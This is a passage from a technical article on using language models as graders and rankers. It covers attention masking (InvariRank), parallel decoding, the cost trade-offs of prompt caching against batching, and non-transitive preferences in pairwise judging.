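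On harm, Xie and Alanwar's larger models did better with batches, largely because single-item grading produced ties. Average grades might have removed much of that advantage. However, no grading scale can give a model a fact that appears only in another passage.

### Keeping items apart inside one prompt

A developer who runs the model can put several items in one prompt and still keep them separate, usually with an *attention mask*, which determines which earlier tokens the model can use as it processes each new one. An ordinary decoder-only model can use all of them.

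Bito, Ren and He (2026) use a stricter mask in InvariRank, the recommender in *One Pass, Any Order*. The prompt gives instructions and a user's history, then 25 candidate films or books. Tokens in a candidate's description can draw on the instructions, the history and earlier tokens of the same description, but not on other candidates.

The mask alone does not remove the effect of a candidate's slot, because attention also depends on the distance between tokens. Suppose the instructions and history fill positions 1 to 300 and the first film takes 40 tokens. The second film would normally start at position 341, farther from the user's history than the first. InvariRank numbers every candidate from 301, as if each came directly after the history.

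The next table compares InvariRank with the same models trained the same way but without the mask and shared numbering. Tau measures how closely the rankings agree when the candidates are given in different orders.

| Model and data | nDCG@10, ordinary | nDCG@10, InvariRank | Tau, ordinary | Tau, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
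| Mistral-7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Mistral-7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

In exact arithmetic, InvariRank's tau would be 1. The small shortfall presumably comes from rounding, which can swap candidates with nearly equal scores.

Most of the gain comes from the mask. For Llama on films, the mask alone gave a tau of 0.919, while shared numbering alone gave 0.539 and severely reduced ranking quality.

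InvariRank lost 0.02 to 0.05 in nDCG@10. Bito and colleagues note that isolating the candidates may discard useful comparisons. The mask may also have hurt models trained without it, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Separate texts do not guarantee separate verdicts

Masking items from one another does not always isolate the verdicts. In *parallel encoding*, the model processes each item separately, then writes its output with access to all of them. Xie and Alanwar point out that three earlier masking methods, designed for long inputs, reusable pieces of prompt and order-independent inputs, work this way. If such a model writes 25 grades in a row, the twelfth can still depend on the other 24 texts and the first 11 grades. Parallel encoding can make the output independent of the items' order, but replacing one item could still change the verdicts on the rest.

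InvariRank avoids this because it generates no verdicts. It scores each candidate by the average log-probability of the tokens in that candidate's description, so the score depends only on that description and the shared text.

*Parallel decoding* keeps written verdicts separate too. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) and *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) present versions of it for asking many questions about one document. The model writes all the answers at once, adding one token to each per step. Each new token can draw only on the document, its own question and its own answer so far. Both methods number token positions as if each question were alone. For grading, the rubric could replace the document, and the items could replace the questions.

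| Method | Can a neighbour's text affect the verdict? | Can an earlier verdict affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel encoding, then a list of verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| InvariRank | No | No |
| Parallel decoding | No | No |
| One item per prompt | No | No |

Even with parallel decoding, an item's label must not reveal its slot, because the number in a label like "item 14" can affect the item's grade.

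Parallel decoding can be faster than separate requests that share a cache. The processor has to read the model's stored record of the document from memory for every new token, and parallel decoding lets all the questions share each read. Zhao and Flanigan measured speeds 3.7 to 6.0 times those of a standard system with its default settings, using CodeLlama-7B and documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The gain fell to 1.3 to 1.9 times on models that store a more compact record, and it also shrinks when the answers are long. It would also be smaller if the questions shared a short grading rubric instead of a long document.

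These methods require control over the model's attention, which hosted services generally don't offer. Their customers can use separate prompts instead.

### What separate prompts cost

Repeating the instructions in a separate prompt for each item adds to the cost, but many services now store, or *cache*, the beginning of a prompt and charge much less for it when a later prompt starts with the same text. OpenAI charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens on most models from GPT-5.6 onwards, and 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra and three others. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a rate of 10%.

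Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item. Let S be the number of shared tokens, L the number of tokens in an item, k the number of items in a batch and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price.

For example, Pipal and colleagues' instructions for coding tweets on four variables took about 2,300 tokens. Suppose each tweet takes 50 tokens, a batch holds 25 tweets and c is 0.1. The last column uses $3 per million input tokens, Anthropic's listed price for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mid-2026.

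| Method | Cost per item | Full-price tokens per tweet | Input cost for 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,350 | $705 |
| One per prompt, cached | cS + L | 280 | $84 |
| Batches of 25, no cache | S/k + L | 142 | $43 |
| Batches of 25, cached | cS/k + L | 59 | $18 |

Caching alone cuts the input cost of separate prompts by 88%, which is 94% of what batching without caching would save. Even with caching, separate prompts here cost about twice as much as uncached batches and nearly five times as much as cached batches.

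Cached separate prompts cost (c − 1/k)S tokens more per item than uncached batches, where c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price, k is the number of items per batch, and S is the length of the shared prefix in tokens. Separate prompts are therefore cheaper when c is below 1/k, which means when batches have fewer than ten items at a cache price of 10%, or fewer than twenty at 5%. On a developer's own hardware, reusing the prefix takes almost no compute, so separate prompts take about as much compute as cached batches.

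The choice affects cost less when items are longer. For essays of 1,000 tokens with the same instructions, cached separate prompts use the equivalent of 1,230 full-price tokens per essay, 13% more than uncached batches.

Short instructions may not be cached, because services cache only prefixes above a minimum length. OpenAI requires 1,024 tokens for its newer models, and Anthropic requires between 512 and 4,096, depending on the model. With a 400-token rubric, which is too short to cache, each tweet would use 450 tokens in its own prompt and 66 in a batch of 25. OpenAI suggests extending a short prefix with useful instructions or examples. If the rubric were extended to 1,024 tokens and cached, each tweet in its own prompt would cost as much as about 152 uncached tokens, though the added text may change the grades.

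The shared text must also come first. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request for grades after the items, so they would need reordering.

The formulas leave out the cost of storing the prefix, which is 1.25 times the normal input price at both companies' default settings. This cost is negligible if one stored copy serves thousands of items, but large jobs may need several copies. With Anthropic, requests sent before the first response begins cannot use the stored copy. OpenAI keeps each copy on a particular machine and may send requests to other machines when traffic is heavy.

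The formulas also omit output tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so 200 tokens of reasoning about each tweet would cost as much as 1,000 input tokens. That is far more than the difference in cost between cached separate prompts and batches.

### Why pairwise comparison is not a full escape

Pairwise comparison, which seems like a compromise between judging items together and apart, shows the model two items at a time. An item's result can still depend on which other item it is paired with. Chatbot evaluations, for example, often compare every system's answers with those of one fixed *baseline* and rank the systems by how often they win, so the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline.

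Like sorting, this assumes that the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that they never form a circle. Suppose instead that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If the baseline's own win rate counts as 50%, each system comes first under a different baseline.

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
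| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that rankings from language model judges are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline because the judges' preferences are non-transitive. It finds cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and also milder cases in which only the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent.

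The softer kind of intransitivity can reverse a ranking. Suppose A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. These preferences don't form a cycle, and A wins both of its comparisons. But if A and B are ranked by how often they beat C as a baseline, B ranks above A, with 67% against 60%.

The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every system with every other. A *Bradley-Terry model*, which is Luce's choice rule applied to pairs, then finds the strengths that best fit all the results. With 20 systems, this takes 190 pairings for each question instead of 19. A version with fewer pairings matches systems that have similar results, as Swiss-style chess tournaments do with players.

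A round robin reduces the effect of intransitive preferences but can't make them consistent, so the result still depends on which systems are included. In the example with a full circle, all three systems tie, but if C is removed, A leads B by 60% to 40%. In a large field, though, any one system affects the result much less than a fixed baseline does.
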